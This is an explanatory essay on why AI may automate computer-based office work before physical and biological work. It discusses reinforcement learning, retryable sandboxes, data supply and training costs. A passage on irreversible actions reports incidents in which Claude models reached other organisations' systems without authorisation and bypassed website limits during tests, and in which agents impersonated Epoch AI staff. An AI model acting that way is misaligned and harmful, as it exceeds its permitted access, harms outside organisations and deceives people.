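# Why AI may automate computer-based office work before robotics and biology

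## The claim and the ideas behind it

Many artificial intelligence (AI) researchers expect AI to master computer work before work with physical objects or living things. On this view, AI will prepare tax returns, write software and answer customers' emails competently some years before it lays bricks, nurses patients or runs a biology laboratory.

The argument that AI may automate office work before robotics and biology rests mainly on how developers train AI, and much less on how hard people find the work. In a digital task, the inputs, actions and results all pass through a computer. Developers can have a model attempt such a task thousands of times at low cost, collect records of people doing it, and often write a program that scores the result. A physical task requires a person or machine to move, shape or measure material things, including living ones, so every attempt uses up equipment,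 materials and time.

The expectation has reached the general press. Fortune (2025) quoted the computer scientist and Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio on the early automation of "the jobs that you can do behind a keyboard". Angelo (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, reported a bolder forecast from Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, that AI would automate all white-collar (office and professional) work within a year and a half.

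### Ability, adoption and employment

Forecasts of this kind often conflate three orders. The capability order is the order in which AI becomes able to do various tasks, the adoption order is the order in which firms hand those tasks over to it, and the employment order is the order in which jobs disappear.

A model may check employees' expense claims accurately in a laboratory while firms keep paying clerks to do it, because connecting the model to the accounts costs money and somebody must be responsible for its errors. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, cites an estimate by Svanberg and colleagues that only 23% of the tasks exposed to automation by computer vision would be worth automating at current costs. Even when firms do automate a task, employment may not fall. Frey and Osborne (2013) explain in *The Future of Employment* that a machine that replaces workers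 also lowers prices, which leaves customers with more to spend and draws new companies into the trade. Employment falls only where the machine replaces more workers than this extra spending and these new companies employ.

In May 2025 Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, predicted a "drop-in white collar worker", an AI that an employer could put in an office worker's place. Fortune (2025) left out the hyphen in "drop-in" and reported in June that he had predicted a "drop in white-collar workers", which turned a claim about AI's capability into one about employment.

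### The forecast of May 2025

Douglas, who worked on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), made the prediction alongside Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic colleague who studied the inner workings of models. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed them both and published the transcript as *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* Douglas thought the drop-in worker was "very likely" within two years (by 2027) and close to certain within five.

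Bricken then made the strongest version of the claim, saying that even if AI progress stalled completely, developers would automate office tasks within five years because the tasks were so valuable and data on them was so easy to collect. If necessary, they would teach the model one task at a time. Douglas agreed that existing algorithms would be enough, provided developers had enough of the right kinds of data. He said the cost of getting that data was trivial compared with the salaries that firms pay for the work.

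So the forecast doesn't depend on better algorithms, but it does require much more work on data. When Patel asked what data he had in mind, Douglas suggested a mixture of recordings of office workers' screens and long tasks with an outcome that is easy to judge, such as whether a website stays up and whether people like it. Nobody had such recordings for a whole economy. By Douglas's own account, as of May 2025 researchers had shown conclusively that training works with good feedback only in competitive programming and mathematics. Extending this to office work in general was an inference by two people who knew the methods firsthand and whose employer sells AI for office work.

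Patel's main objection was that a model loses what it has learned when a session ends, whereas a human assistant improves over months. Douglas conceded that there was no evidence of models learning from as few examples as people do. His forecast could still be right, because a developer can make up for slow learning with more examples and more attempts, as long as both are easy to get.

They are much harder to get outside the computer, so Douglas expected progress there to take longer. Programmers have left a vast public record of their work on the internet, but no comparable record exists of how people move their hands and bodies. He therefore thought Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines struggle with physical skills that people find effortless, was "a little bit fake", because with enough recordings of human movement, robotics would advance as fast as software engineering had.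 Progress in biology would depend partly on how fast cells grow. He expected progress in the physical world to lag by roughly a decade.

### How a model learns an office task

These arguments rely on three kinds of training, and the expense claim can illustrate all three. A clerk enters each receipt under the right category, rejects those that company rules exclude and adds up the rest.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of a very large body of recorded data. Bricken described a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training rewards the model according to the probability it gave to the token that came next. Every token provides feedback, so the training signal is dense. The data include accounting manuals, travel policies and people's complaints about refused claims, so a pretrained model can write something that looks like an expense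 claim, although it has never processed one.

Imitation learning trains a model on recorded examples of the task done well. A developer might collect several thousand bundles of receipts, together with the entries that experienced clerks made for them, and train the model until its entries match theirs. The developer doesn't need a way to score new claims, but does need to find and pay good clerks. The model also learns the clerks' habitual mistakes along with their skill.

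In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts at a task. The developer builds a training environment and a verifier. For expense claims, the environment could be a copy of the accounting software loaded with test receipts, and the verifier a program that compares the finished claim with the correct one. A correct claim earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Training makes the steps that led to a reward more likely, then the software resets and the model tries again. The reward is a sparse signal because the model gets only one number after a long series of steps, and a model that never succeeds learns nothing from it.

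That last difficulty is why the kinds of training work best in combination. Douglas recalled that older reinforcement learning systems improved little for a long time while they learned the basic mechanics of their surroundings. Language models mostly skip this phase because pretraining has already made them good enough to succeed occasionally.

The mixture changed in 2025. According to Karpathy (2025), in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, the laboratories began the year with an established sequence of pretraining, supervised fine-tuning (a form of imitation learning) and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between answers supply the reward. They then added a major new stage, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. Douglas explained that this stage is attractive because people are poor judges of which answer is better and tend, for example, to be swayed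 by length, while a unit test, a small program that checks whether code does what it should, gives a much cleaner signal.

### The forecasts of 2003 and 2013

Long before this, economists had ranked tasks by how easily the computers of their time could automate them, and their rankings differed from this one.

*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) divided work into routine tasks, which a machine can do by following explicit programmed rules, and nonroutine tasks. It classed driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled cheque as nonroutine because nobody could write down the rules by which people do them. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that "we can know more than we can tell". Such know-how is called tacit knowledge.

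Their model of the economy fits in one line:

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

Q is output, R is routine labour, C is computer capital, N is nonroutine labour, and β is a number between 0 and 1. The model adds R and C together, so computers can replace routine workers outright, and pay for routine work falls with the price of computing. N multiplies their sum, so cheaper computing makes nonroutine workers more productive. The price of computing therefore links capability, adoption and employment in the model.

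The distinction between routine and nonroutine tasks described the late twentieth century well. Autor and colleagues scored American jobs on each kind of task and set the average for 1960 at the 50th percentile. By 1998 the average for routine office tasks had fallen to the 44th percentile, and the average for nonroutine analytical tasks had risen to the 59th. Both office and manual work included routine tasks, such as record-keeping and repetitive assembly, and nonroutine ones, such as legal writing and truck driving. Autor and colleagues expected computers to help lawyers a good deal but to have little effect on truck drivers.

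Ten years later, Frey and Osborne argued that data had extended the range of tasks computers could do. Nobody can write down complete rules for translation, but the United Nations publishes its documents in six languages, and a program can learn from them and measure its accuracy against them. They reasoned that, with enough data, computers could take over any nonroutine task outside three bottlenecks: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. They kept the 2003 equation but let N stand only for labour of those three kinds.

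Frey and Osborne labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, and described each by nine variables from a survey of American jobs, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. They then trained a statistical classifier on these labels to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. Occupations with a probability above 0.7 made up 47% of American employment, and they thought those jobs were potentially automatable within "perhaps a decade or two". The classifier reproduced the hand labels well, which shows that the labels were consistent with the nine variables, but not that they were right. Some of its results differed from the labels. Waiters, for example, were labelled as not automatable but came out at 0.94. Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs could be automated, and expressly declined to forecast how many people would work in each occupation.

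| Work | Autor and colleagues: effect of computers | Frey and Osborne: probability of automation | If digital tasks come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | Replace workers | 0.98 | Early |
| Legal writing | Assist workers | 0.035 (lawyers) | Early |
| Writing software | Not listed | 0.042 (application developers) | Early |
| Truck driving | Little effect | 0.79 (heavy trucks) | Late |
| Cleaning buildings | Little effect | 0.66 | Late |

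The forecasts all agree about bookkeeping but differ on software, law and physical work. Frey and Osborne's 2013 ranking put software and law among the safest occupations, but gave construction labourers a 0.88 probability of automation and restaurant cooks 0.96. Software is the most curious case, because Frey and Osborne wrote in the same paper that large databases of code might eventually let algorithms learn to program better than people. Their ranking didn't reflect that possibility because it counted the originality a job demands as a barrier to automation.

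Erdil, writing in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, blames the forecasting method, which assumes that future systems will do the same things as present ones, only better. He quotes the 2013 paper's opening premise, that a computer can only do what a programmer has specified, and notes that deep learning overturned it. This is a little unfair to the paper, which goes on to explain how data loosens the premise. Its mistake was to predict that creative work would hold out because nobody can state clearly what makes an idea good. Erdil wants forecasters to ask how much data a task offers, how hard it is to tell a model whether it succeeded, and how well evolution has equipped people for the task. The argument that digital work will be automated first relies on the first two questions. His warning also applies to that argument, insofar as it assumes that reinforcement learning will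 keep working as it does now.

### Specifying and verifying

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who also worked on Tesla's self-driving software, explained the difference between the old forecasts and the new one in a short essay, *Verifiability* (November 2025). He wrote that someone forecasting in the 1980s how computers would affect jobs should have asked whether a programmer could specify the task, as with typing or bookkeeping. With neural networks, developers specify only an objective, and an automatic search finds a program that meets it. The useful question is now whether the result of the task can be verified, because a model can practise any task whose results can be scored.

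Practice requires an environment with three properties:

- It is resettable: a new attempt can start from the same state.
- It is efficient: the model can make a great many attempts.
- It is rewardable: some automatic process can score each attempt.

The expense claim has all three properties, because the developer can restore the copy of the accounting software, run thousands of copies side by side, and compare totals. Repairing a leaking roof has none of them, at least without a good deal of machinery. Jason Wei, another AI researcher, had published a related list of five properties earlier in 2025.

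Karpathy expected AI to improve quickly at verifiable tasks, possibly surpassing the best human experts. For the rest, developers must hope that skill carries over from other tasks or rely on imitation, which he called a weaker method. He said progress lags on creative and strategic work, and on tasks that combine real-world knowledge, context and common sense.

Much office work fits that description. A memo advising a company whether to enter a new market is an entirely digital task, yet no program can score it, and it may take years to learn whether the advice was good. Karpathy's essay therefore only partly supports Douglas and Bricken's forecast. It gives a reason to expect quick progress on expense claims and software, but no reason to expect it on memos, unless skill carries over to them or developers find an acceptable substitute for a score.

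Karpathy later argued that a model's capability at a task also depends on how much attention the laboratories give the task in training, how well their data cover it and how much money it is worth. He made the argument in a talk to company founders, which he had an AI model write up and published as *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026). He suggested that GPT-4 may have improved at chess more because its training data included extra chess games than because its general intelligence had increased.

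Douglas had told Patel much the same a year earlier. He said AI had become good at math and competitive programming first partly because researchers at AI labs admired those skills in one another, while few cared whether a model could build a spreadsheet. Patel asked whether AI would reliably do a person's taxes by the end of 2026, and Douglas would commit only to company expense reports. He said taxes depended on whether someone at a lab cared enough to train a model to do them, which he guessed would take one person about a month.

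## Why cheap retries matter

The time and money needed to train a model on expense claims or tax returns depend largely on how many attempts the model needs and how long and expensive each one is. Retryability is how quickly and cheaply a model can attempt a task again from the same starting state. Tasks in an accounting program are far more retryable than tasks involving a robot arm or living cells.

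### One cycle of training

For the expense claim, one cycle of reinforcement learning has five steps:

1. The training software opens a copy of the accounting program with a fixed set of test receipts and an empty claim. This is the start state.
2. The model makes an attempt. It receives a screenshot, clicks or types something, receives the next screenshot, and continues until it submits the claim or runs out of time.
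3. The verifier returns a reward of 1 or 0.
4. The training software uses the reward to update the model.
5. The software wipes the claim and restores the start state. This is the reset.

The model usually makes a whole batch of attempts before each update. The simplest rule for the update is the policy gradient ("policy" is the field's word for the way a model chooses its actions):

θ_new = θ + α × (1/N) × Σ rᵢ × ∇ log π(τᵢ)

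- θ stands for the model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine what it does.
- α is the learning rate, a small number that sets how far each update moves the parameters.
- N is the number of attempts in the batch, and Σ adds up the terms for all of them.
- τᵢ is attempt number i, written out as the full series of the model's actions.
- rᵢ is the reward for that attempt.
- π(τᵢ) is the probability that the model, with its current parameters, would produce exactly that series of actions.
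- ∇ log π(τᵢ) is the direction in which to move the parameters to raise the logarithm of that probability fastest.

Training adjusts the parameters to make each attempt more likely, and the reward scales the adjustment. A failed attempt has a reward of 0, so it contributes nothing. If all N attempts fail, the parameters don't change, however much computing the attempts used.

As a simplified example, suppose the model has a single parameter θ and files a hotel bill under the right category with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The rule moves θ by α(1 − p) after a correct filing and leaves it unchanged after a wrong one. Only a fraction p of filings are correct, so the average movement per attempt is α × p × (1 − p). That is 0.0099α for a model that is right 1% of the time and 0.25α for one that is right half the time, so the better model's parameter moves about 25 times as far per attempt.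 This explains why the older systems that Douglas described to Patel started slowly.

In practice, training systems refine this rule. In *CUA-Gym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models to operate office software and weighted each attempt by its reward minus the average for a group of attempts at the same task, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With rewards of 0 and 1, a lone success among 100 attempts gets a weight of about 10, while each success in a group where half succeed gets a weight of 1. The model also learns from failures, which get a negative weight, but only if another attempt in the group did better.

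### How many attempts it takes

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that N attempts all fail is (1 − p)^N. At p = 1%, a developer who wants a 99% chance of at least one success needs 459 attempts, because 0.99^459 is just under 0.01. At p = 10% the number is 44, and at p = 0.1% it is 4,603. For small p the number is roughly 4.6/p, so if a model's success rate is ten times lower, the developer needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of a success.

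The formula assumes that p is above zero, so it applies only once earlier training has made an occasional success possible.

The same 459 attempts take very different amounts of time in software, robotics and biology. Suppose a developer can run 1,000 software sandboxes (isolated copies of a program) at once, and each attempt takes 5 minutes and costs ten cents in computing. A robot needs 2 minutes per attempt, including the time to put everything back, and costs $35 an hour in wear and a technician's wages. A biology experiment takes one week and uses a $1,000 plastic plate with 96 small wells of cells, each of which counts as one attempt. These prices are illustrative.

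| Setting | Attempts at once | Time for 459 attempts | Cost of 459 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software sandboxes | 1,000 | 5 minutes | $46 |
| One robot | 1 | About 15 hours | About $540 |
| One plate of cells at a time | 96 | 5 weeks | $5,000 |

Even at a dollar per attempt, the software would still cost less than the robot.

Money can shorten some of these times. A laboratory that runs five plates side by side finishes in one week, and a company with 459 robots would finish in two minutes. But spending more can't make the cells grow in less than a week, and training needs many rounds in succession, because each round starts from the model that the last update produced. A hundred rounds of 459 attempts would take the software a little over eight hours. The single robot would need 64 days of nonstop work, and the cells would need nearly two years, even with all five plates running at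 once.

### Building somewhere to practise

The software figures leave out the cost of building the sandbox. Sandboxes are usually built from containers, which are packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run. A computer can start, copy and delete a container without affecting anything outside it.

Real websites make poor training environments. Wang and colleagues point out that these sites require logins, limit how many requests a visitor can make, and change in ways that can't be undone before the next attempt. Developers therefore build copies. *CUA-Sandbox* (Yan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the progression from WebArena, a set of self-hosted websites published in 2024, and OSWorld, which covers desktop computers, to AndroidWorld, which added mobile devices in 2025. DreamGym, also from 2025, replaced the software with a model that predicts how the environment will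 respond to an action.

Writing one task by hand, with its start state and scoring program, takes an expert hours. At $100 an hour, five hours would cost more than ten times as much as the 459 attempts. Wang and colleagues, most of them at the University of Hong Kong and Alibaba, had AI agents do this work. One agent studied a real web application and wrote a specification for a copy, another programmed the copy, and a third clicked every button and reported any differences from the specification. The agents built 94 imitation web applications this way, and the researchers added 16 desktop programs. Other agents then produced 32,112 tasks to carry out in them.

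Resets are easy because the developer loads a starting state into an unchanged program. One imitation mail application can open with an empty inbox, a project close to its deadline or a large backlog. Each attempt has its own session, so many copies of the model can practise at once without seeing one another's changes.

Wang and colleagues trained two models on about 10,900 of these tasks, after a short stage of imitation learning on another model's successful attempts. On OSWorld-Verified, a test of desktop tasks, the smaller model's score rose from 54.5% to 62.1% and the larger model's from 62.2% to 72.6%. On WebArena, which was kept out of training, the gains were only 3.7 and 2.0 points, so practice on copies carried over only weakly to new websites. The researchers also found that increasing the number of environments from 10 to 80 improved the models more than adding attempts in the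 same few environments. Repeated attempts therefore help most when a developer also has many different programs for the model to practise in, which someone has to build.

Running the copies also costs money. The conventional method gives each attempt its own container, so a thousand attempts at one shopping site load that site into memory a thousand times. Yan and colleagues keep one copy of the program running and give each attempt a private set of the things it can change, such as databases, files and login sessions. A reset replaces only that private set. In tests with eight attempts running at once, this method completed up to 6.2 times as many attempts in the same time and cut the memory for each by up to 9.2 times. A small model trained this way was about as capable as one trained in ordinary containers.

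Yan and colleagues warn that simulated software leaves out hidden states and real side effects. A model that has mastered a simulated payroll program may still make mistakes in the real one, much as a robot trained in simulation may stumble on a real floor.

Patel asked whether developers would have to spend a decade building practice environments for one small skill after another. Douglas answered that they face a trade-off between paying people to break a task into small steps with a score for each and paying for more computing so the model can keep trying until it earns the final reward. In May 2025, he said, companies were spending more on computing than on people.

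### The falling price of an attempt

Computing has since become much cheaper relative to what it can do. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. In January 2025, the cheapest way to score 75% on a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

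If the price of an office attempt fell at the same rate, the $46 bill for 459 attempts would drop to about $3.50 within a year, while the technician who resets the robot would cost the same. Digital tasks would therefore become even cheaper to retry relative to physical ones, even if developers didn't change how they train models.

There are several reasons to expect prices to fall more slowly. The five benchmarks in the full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), cover mathematics, science and games of skill, and none involves operating office software. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a lower figure, between 5-fold and 10-fold a year, on benchmarks that included software engineering. Roodman and Bye also found that the price of a newly reached score falls 66% per quarter at first, but only 32% per quarter two years later. And they measured what customers pay, which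 may be less than the true cost if AI companies sell at a loss.

Part of the saving comes from small new models that match the scores of large old ones. A laboratory training its most capable model does not get this part of the saving, because it has to run that model for every attempt. Douglas said developers look for a medium-sized model. A tiny model runs very fast but never finds the reward, while an enormous one learns more from each attempt but runs too slowly to make enough of them.

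The supply of suitable hardware is growing too. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of the group's publications, AI chips' capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Actions that nobody can undo

Office work includes many steps that a worker cannot undo. A sender cannot take back an email once the recipient has read it. A bank may not return a mistaken payment, and a supplier who has heard a company's highest offer will remember it in the next round of talks.

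In a sandbox these actions are harmless, because no email is delivered and the money isn't real. But success often depends on how another person responds, so the developer has to simulate that person too, usually with another model. A model can then bargain with a simulated supplier thousands of times from the same starting point, but the skill it learns will transfer to real suppliers only as far as they behave like the simulated one.

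Repeated attempts help a model learn in training, but on the job they raise the chance of a mistake. A model that succeeds 1% of the time in training has a 99% chance of at least one success to learn from in 459 attempts. Likewise, a model that gets 1% of real payments wrong has a 99% chance of making at least one mistake in 459 payments. This is more of an obstacle to adoption than to capability, since a firm can have the model prepare payments and a person approve them, but the approvals use up some of the saving.

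Live systems can cause problems even when developers only intend to test a model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which versions of its model Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records of model activity, including some from reinforcement learning environments, and found no other case as severe.

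A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company had cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Also in October, AI agents in another organisation's evaluation probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff.

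These cases come from testing and internal use, but they also matter for training. Attempts are cheap because developers can run thousands of them without watching each one, which is safe only if every attempt stays inside the sandbox. Without access to the live web, developers must copy whatever parts of the internet a task requires, which makes the training environment more expensive to build.

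### Tasks that take days

Long tasks weaken software's advantage even when nothing irreversible happens. If five minutes of a model's work costs ten cents, two days of continuous work costs about $58, and 459 attempts cost about $26,000. With enough sandboxes, a developer could run all 459 at once, but a hundred successive two-day rounds of training would still take 200 days.

Patel asked whether progress would slow as each attempt took more computing. Bricken agreed that harder tasks need more training, but said people are good at breaking a task into pieces and practising the difficult ones. Once models can handle the basics, he said, they can "rehearse, or fast-forward to the more difficult parts". Douglas said the time each attempt takes is a big complication, but thought developers could run enough attempts in parallel for many tasks.

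The formula for repeated attempts supports Bricken's argument. Suppose a task has two hard stages, each of which the model passes 10% of the time, and the rest is easy. The model completes the whole task 1% of the time, so it needs 459 full attempts for a 99% chance of at least one success. If it practises each stage separately, it needs 44 attempts per stage for the same chance of passing it, or 88 shorter attempts in all. Software makes this practical. Yan and colleagues' system can save a program's state partway through a task and start many new attempts from there, so a model can practise reconciling a set of accounts without re-entering the figures each time.

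Rehearsal works only if the developer can score each stage separately, and some mistakes show up only at the end. An analyst who picks the wrong companies for a comparison on Monday can still write a clear and accurate report about them on Thursday. Practising only Thursday's work would never expose the error, and scoring Monday's choice requires a judge who already knows which companies belong in the comparison. The easily judged outcomes that Douglas had in mind, such as a website that stays up, also come only at the end of a long task, so a developer who relies on them has to pay to run each attempt in full.

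## The records that office work leaves behind

A model can learn from practice only if it already succeeds occasionally, and most of its early successes come from training on text and code that people wrote for other purposes. For example, accountants have published manuals, and programmers have posted their code.

### How much text there is

Developers measure text in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model learns to predict. A token averages about 0.8 English words, so a 1,000-word memo is roughly 1,250 tokens.

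In June 2024 Epoch AI estimated that there are about 300 trillion tokens of public, human-written text good enough for training, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues reached this figure by revising the method of their 2022 paper, *Will we run out of data?* They estimated that the roughly 250 billion web pages in Google's index contain about 510 trillion tokens. They then assumed that only 10% to 40% of web text is worth using, and adjusted upwards because training a model on the same text several times can be useful. The 300 trillion therefore counts some text more than once, and the distinct usable text is probably between 50 and 200 trillion tokens.

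In 2022, they first estimated that there were only about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, which they expected developers to use up by 2024. They raised the estimate after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages could work better than collections of books and papers. They now expect developers to be using the whole stock sometime between 2026 and 2032.

The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained the larger of its two newest models on 33 trillion tokens, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). A person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need about 200,000 years to read that much. Tramel, who keeps a list of disclosed training sets, gives about 40 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 4 Scout and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen 3. Each of these sets is a little over a tenth of the estimated stock. They are also smaller than Villalobos and colleagues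 predicted. Their trend had the largest sets growing 2.4-fold a year from about 10 trillion tokens, which would give 58 trillion after two years. But Tramel lists only models that anyone can download, which leaves out the strongest commercial ones.

### A head start for practice

DeepSeek tested its larger model after pretraining, before any reinforcement learning. The model solved, on the first try, 76.8% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, and 64.5% of those in MATH, a set of mathematics problems. These scores don't come from web text alone, because DeepSeek added recorded work by AI agents late in pretraining to improve the model's coding. Still, a model that already solves this many problems gives reinforcement learning plenty of successes to build on.

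Companies that build training tasks look for ones the model sometimes passes. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the business for Epoch AI's newsletter, and several wanted tasks that the model passes 2% or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A model with a 2% success rate has a 73% chance of passing at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 6% at a 0.1% success rate. One interviewee would also include some tasks the model always fails, because practice on easier ones can bring them within reach. The same interviewee would drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

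The older systems that Douglas described had no pretraining and started slowly. Those that learned Go by playing against themselves avoided part of this problem, because almost every game has a winner to reward. Filing an expense claim involves no opponent, so a model that knew nothing about accounting could submit claims indefinitely and score zero on all of them.

Patel asked Douglas whether practice adds any ability. He cited a paper from Tsinghua University in which a pretrained model, given enough tries, answered questions as well as a model that had also gone through reinforcement learning. That result suggests practice only makes the right answer more frequent. Douglas doubted that the researchers had used nearly as much computing for reinforcement learning as developers use for pretraining, and pointed out that DeepMind's game-playing systems had surpassed human players by learning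 from rewards. For much office work it hardly matters who is right, because a model that goes from filing claims correctly 2% of the time to 98% becomes useful even if practice added no new ability. It matters more for tasks that public text barely covers.

### What the record leaves out

Most public text is finished work. A company's annual report is online, but the discarded drafts, the call to check a figure and the finance director's comments on the second version are not. Software is a partial exception because public code repositories keep the history of changes as well as the result.

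For other office work, that history is in private emails and chat messages. Epoch AI left them out of its estimate because using them would raise legal problems and they are scattered across competing platforms.

Some of the missing knowledge was never written down. A clerk who has handled thousands of receipts may sense that a restaurant bill is suspicious without being able to say why. Other knowledge is written down as rules that apply to only one employer, such as what counts as client entertainment or which manager can approve an exception. A model can't learn these rules from other companies' documents, and the rules may change next year.

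### How laboratories buy it

One way to fill the gaps is to pay professionals to write examples. Mercor, which recruits them, says about 30,000 people work on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026). The article follows Katya, a writer who blamed ChatGPT for the loss of her previous work. She joined several hundred people who were inventing possible user requests, writing an ideal answer to each, and listing in detail what made it ideal. Each example took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. The project stopped two days after she started and was later cancelled.

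Specialists can earn much more than the $45 an hour that first caught Katya's attention. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, up 70% on a year earlier. About 91% of it came from companies that build AI models, and Mercor pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to its contractors. The Mercor figures come from a financial document that The Information obtained and 茄子 (2026) relayed in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*.

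AI laboratories also collect real work. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, citing a report by Wired, describes how OpenAI and the data company Handshake AI asked contractors for files from past or current jobs, along with the original request for each. OpenAI supplied a tool to help them remove confidential details. This data contains the request and the finished work, but not the steps between them.

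Screen recordings would supply those steps. Douglas said that if developers could pretrain on "every screen in America", they could use reinforcement learning on very different tasks, where the reward comes only after a long series of actions. But employers would have to agree to the recording, and the recordings would capture the same private messages that Epoch AI thought developers were unlikely to use at scale.

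The remaining purchases are practice software and graded tasks. A graded task pairs a request with a way to score the result. The research firm SemiAnalysis says a copy of a website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds, which it can reuse for later models. Barber and Denain heard figures of around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack. Most graded tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and a laboratory that wants exclusive use pays four or five times as much. Barber and Denain also cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year.

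Running the attempts may cost more than writing the task. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts per task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and $15 per million tokens, or $480 per training run. Using the task in five runs would cost $2,400. Each attempt costs $7.50 on these assumptions, 75 times the ten cents assumed earlier for a short office task, because the attempts are much longer. Mechanize sells training tasks and uses this estimate to argue that laboratories should buy expensive ones.

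### Testing the economic argument

Bookkeeping is a good test of Bricken and Douglas's claim that office salaries would justify teaching a model one task at a time. If about 1.5 million American bookkeeping clerks each earn about $50,000 a year, their wages total about $75 billion a year.

The American government's catalogue of occupations lists 18,797 job tasks for 923 occupations, or about 20 each, according to Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*. If a developer buys 500 graded examples of each of a bookkeeper's 20 tasks, at the top of the usual price range, the budget looks like this:

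| Item | Quantity | Price each | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded tasks | 10,000 | $2,000 | $20 million |
| Copies of complex software | 10 | $300,000 | $3 million |
| Computing for practice | 10,000 tasks | $2,400 | $24 million |
| Total | | | $47 million |

That cost is 0.06% of bookkeepers' yearly wages, or what they earn in about an hour and a quarter. If firms handed over 1% of the work and the developer kept a tenth of the wages saved, the developer would earn $75 million a year and recover its money in under eight months.

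However, ten thousand tasks may be far too few, since Wang and colleagues' models made only modest gains from about that many. But even a budget 100 times larger, $4.7 billion, would be about 6% of one year's wages, so Douglas's argument holds up well for bookkeeping.

The financial incentive to collect this data is weaker for small occupations, because the data cost about the same however many people do the job. An occupation with 5,000 workers earning an average of $50,000 has a wage bill of $250 million. If firms handed 1% of the work to AI and the developer kept a tenth of the savings, the developer would earn $250,000 a year and need 188 years to recover $47 million in data costs. If firms handed over a fifth of the work, the developer would still need more than nine years. Developers can lower the cost by reusing examples across related jobs, since many office workers use the same spreadsheets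 and email programs.

Buying the same package for all 923 occupations, including the mostly physical ones, would cost about $43 billion. That is a tiny fraction of the tens of trillions of dollars that Patel estimates the world's knowledge workers earn each year, but more than 40 times the sum Anthropic reportedly discussed. Much of the work also remains to be done, since public benchmarks cover only 924 of the 18,797 job tasks by Mercor's count. That count is only a rough guide to how much remains, because benchmarks are tests rather than training data and laboratories have private collections.

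Companies can also buy good examples only so quickly. Barber and Denain's interviewees named quality control as the main bottleneck, because a company has to find people to supervise its contractors and check that the contractors aren't passing off a language model's output as their own. One laboratory researcher complained of large numbers of useless training environments built on buggy copies of websites.

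### The objection that models should learn on the job

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argued that the laboratories' spending on a growing trade in training environments was evidence against forecasts that AI will soon do nearly all knowledge work. People don't need to rehearse every program they might use, he reasoned, so if models will soon learn on the job as people do, there is no point in training them beforehand to use Excel or a web browser. If they won't, AI that can do nearly all knowledge work isn't close.

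This doesn't quite answer Bricken, who concedes that models may never learn on the job but says developers will automate office tasks anyway. The two sides disagree about how much of a job consists of tasks worth building training data for.

Patel's example is a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only resembles one. An AI researcher at the same dinner replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that a model could easily learn the task. Patel answered that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, so somebody would have to repeat the training for each laboratory, and then again for its next small task. Suppose a technician earns $35 an hour and spends two hours a week on such slides, at a cost of $3,640 a year. One hundred graded examples at $200 each would cost $20,000, as much as five and a half years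 of the technician's time on slides. The laboratory could label its own slides for much less, but it would also have to label examples for every other small judgment its staff make.

One reply is that teaching a skill once, in training, is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but thinks people underestimate how much of a job depends on one company's ways of working.

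A model can read about those ways of working when it starts a task. Douglas said in May 2025 that developers had so far relied on giving models written notes to consult, and that nobody knew whether this would be enough or whether the model's parameters would have to change for each user. Models can now take in a lot of text at once. DeepSeek trained its new models on sequences of up to a million tokens, or about 800,000 words, which is enough for a company's manuals and much of its correspondence. Using that much text well is harder, and before reinforcement learning the larger model scored 51.5% on LongBench-V2, a test of understanding long documents. Written notes also leave out any practices that nobody has recorded.

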